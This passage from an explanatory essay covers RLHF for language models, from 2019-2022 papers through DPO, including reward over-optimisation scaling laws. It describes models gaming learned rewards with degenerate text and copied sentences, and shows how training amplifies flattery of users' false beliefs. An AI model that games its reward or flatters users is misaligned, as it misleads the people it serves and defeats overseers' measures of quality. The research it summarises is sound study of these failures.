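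Some of the difficulties with robots disappear with language models. Each answer gets exactly one reward, so an arbitrary constant in the learned reward can't encourage the agent to stop early. The agent also starts out writing fluent text, whereas a robot starts with random movements, so people have something to judge from the beginning. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new output layer, so it doesn't have to learn English from a few thousand comparisons.

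However, reading takes much longer than watching a clip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that its 64,832 comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours to label. Even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, whereas comparing clips of robots and games took three to five seconds.

### From happy endings to instructions

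A year earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million adjustable weights, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In their simplest tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, which made better use of the time they spent reading the excerpt. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices, people preferred it to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on four times as many choices made almost no difference.

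Training models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts took far more labels, up to 60,000. Online feedback also seemed to help with summaries, though it made no difference for the style tasks. People preferred summaries from a model trained with online feedback over those from a model trained only on labels of the original GPT-2's output, for 64% of posts and 65% of articles.

Online feedback was hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the labelling company noticed a careless labeller, that person's judgements might already have trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches. In each round, people judge a batch of answers, the reward model trains on their judgements, and the language model trains on the frozen reward model. People then judge the new model's answers. This makes quality easier to control,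 but the language model spends each round training on a frozen reward, and agents in games had found lasting loopholes when trained that way.

Stiennon and colleagues used batches of human comparisons to train larger models to summarise Reddit posts. In 61% of cases, labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the people who posted. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. Training the larger of the two comparison-trained models, which had 6.7 billion weights, took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics card, so computing was no longer the small expense it had been in 2017.

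In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might type. It used the method to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking gave one comparison, so a ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

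Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They chose the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. Some of this gain came from the written examples, since training GPT-3 to imitate them had already improved it considerably. Labellers who had provided no training data showed similar preferences, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of one team. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group of labellers and researchers, not human values in general.

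### The penalty for drifting

All three projects used a protection that the robots of 2017 didn't have. The language model loses reward for giving an answer a higher probability than the starting model did. If ρ is the starting model and π is the model in training, the total reward for an answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable costs 2.3β, and one that has become less probable earns a bonus. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the penalty can be applied token by token even though the learned reward arrives at the end.

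The best policy under this combined reward has a simple form:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reward model greatly overrates one that is cheerful nonsense. The table uses invented rewards and starting probabilities.

| Answer | Learned reward | Starting model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
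|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 50% | 72% | 14% |
| Dull | 0 | 49.9% | 27% | 0.3% |
| Nonsense | 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 85% |

With β = 1, the helpful answer's total reward is 1 − ln(0.72 / 0.50), or about 0.63. The nonsense has a learned reward of 3, but it has become almost eleven times as probable as before, so a penalty of 2.37 reduces its total to 0.63 as well. Shifting more probability to either answer would therefore not improve the policy's average total reward. With β = 0.25, the penalty for drifting is so small that the policy produces mostly nonsense.

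Ziegler and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive text. The model produced strings of words such as "instantly easily easily easily". The penalty keeps the model close to text on which the reward model is reliable, and it also preserves some variety in the answers. In the style tasks, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only the style.

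The penalty can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the model's text close to natural language. The labelling instructions said to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

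### How far can training go?

Stiennon and colleagues trained several models with penalties of different strengths and had people compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. A little training on the learned reward improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually the learned reward was higher for summaries that people thought were worse.

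Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then maximized the smaller models' rewards and measured how the large model's score changed.

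They did this with reinforcement learning and also with a simpler method, *best-of-n*, which draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d as the square root of the KL, the true score's rise above the starting level closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 above its starting level when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the score is back at its starting level. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

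Random errors in the reward model alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high learned reward would raise the true score by less than the learned reward, but it would still raise it on average. For the true score to fall, its link with the learned reward has to weaken or reverse as answers become less like the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

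Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making the language model itself larger didn't make the decline start sooner.

In these experiments, the drift penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't improve the true score at any given amount of drift. It therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. Their formula suggests that collecting new comparisons would help more. If training consists of k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final score should rise by bd ln k, although they derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

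Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

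σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more drift can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Because the number of comparisons appears inside a logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by about a fifth.

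The researchers tested the general shape of this law with up to 300,000 comparisons and three sizes of reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in the 2022 work, a large reward model took the place of people, so neither study covers the errors that arise when people choose the worse answer.

### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy can also be used backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward can be worked out from the policy:

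r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, because it involves every possible answer to the prompt. But it is the same for every answer, so it cancels when people compare two answers to one prompt. In the table with β = 1, the logarithm is 0.37 for the helpful answer and −0.63 for the dull one, a difference of 1, which is also the difference between their learned rewards.

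Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* to remove two stages of training. They replaced the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β ln(π/ρ) and adjusted the language model itself until its probabilities fit people's choices, which requires only the usual cross-entropy loss. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

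Direct preference optimization needs no separate reward network or reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In tests on models with up to six billion weights, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a short dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as more stable.

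The drawback of direct preference optimisation is that the language model learns only from answers already in the data set. With a separate reward model, it can try new answers to new prompts and have them scored, as InstructGPT did on its 31,000 unlabelled prompts. A separate reward model can also pick the best of many answers, and researchers can test the reward model by training a new agent on it. Direct preference optimisation leaves an implicit reward, β ln(π/ρ), that a program can calculate for any answer. But the basic method never uses this reward to score new answers during training, so nothing corrects the model when its own writing moves away from the examples.

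Over-optimisation persisted without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), three versions of the direct approach showed the same rise and fall in quality on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the models could drift far from their starting point, they usually did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was also a poor predictor of the quality of a model's summaries. Correcting for excessive length didn't prevent the decline.

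### Approval and accuracy

People can prefer an answer that isn't good, just as they preferred the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. In 2019, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. A program that always copied the first three sentences did even better with the same labellers.

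Copying made the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of articles from each model. For the model that copied, 26 of the post summaries and 29 of the article summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether sentences came from the source, which is quick, and paid less attention to whether the summary was useful.

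People may similarly prefer a summary because it is longer. About a third of the advantage of the largest comparison-trained model in 2020 came from longer summaries. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

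Flattery can arise in the same way. Suppose a user mentions a false belief while asking a question. If labellers tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and the language model learns to agree whether the user is right or wrong. Labellers may also prefer a confident, well-written mistake if they don't know the subject and have no time to check. As with the robot hand, held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal either problem.

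Training can amplify labellers' slight preference for flattery. If labellers choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of about 0.5. With β = 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or 7.4. A model that flattered half the time before training would then do so 88% of the time.

InstructGPT shows that training on approval can also make a model more truthful. When answers should have used only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers can check such answers against the prompt, so they can reward accuracy more easily. However, InstructGPT sometimes responded as if a false assumption in an instruction were true. This looks like flattery, but the model may have lacked the knowledge to correct the assumption. The experiments of 2019, 2020 and 2022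 show how approval can diverge from quality, but not how often this leads to flattery, because they didn't measure flattery directly.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI said it really cared about.

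After the copying episode, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This kind of supervision works well against carelessness and misunderstanding, but it can't help when the researchers would be fooled too. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labellers to describe a problem with an answer or propose a correction, which people may do more consistently than weighing one fault against another. Stiennon's team proposed training AI systems to help people judge answers they can't easily evaluate. The team didn't test either idea, and a helper trained on approval could learn to be persuasive instead of accurate.

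### What programs and AI judges can take over

AI models can supply many of the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues describe one approach, in which people write guidelines on a quality such as harmlessness and a language model uses them to judge pairs of answers. Human judgement then enters mostly through the guidelines and the feedback used to train the judge. At two minutes each, the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues obtained from a reward model would have taken people 10,000 hours. However, a language model trained on such comparisons can learn the judge's mistakes, including any bias towards long or flattering answers that the judge learned from people.

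In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer without a learned reward, by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code on a set of tests. Developers now also train language models on such checks. How persuasively the model presents a number doesn't affect the reward. However, the checks cover only what people put into them. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a correct number can follow from faulty reasoning.

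ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of summaries, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, which is only related to quality. On summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On summaries from the better model trained on comparisons, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the learned reward still agreed 62% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected for the learned reward.

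Much of what people ask language models for has no single correct answer. Among the customers' prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-3 to imitate correct answers, each on a large collection of public language tasks that a program can usually score. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time.

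Language models therefore still need people to judge what a program can't check, just as a program could measure Hopper's forward speed but not the elegance of a backflip. Better language models haven't changed this, because a program can test only for a property that somebody has already defined. A single request can require both tests and human judgement. If a user asks for a program and an explanation of how it works, tests can reject code that fails, but someone still has to decide which explanation is clearer.
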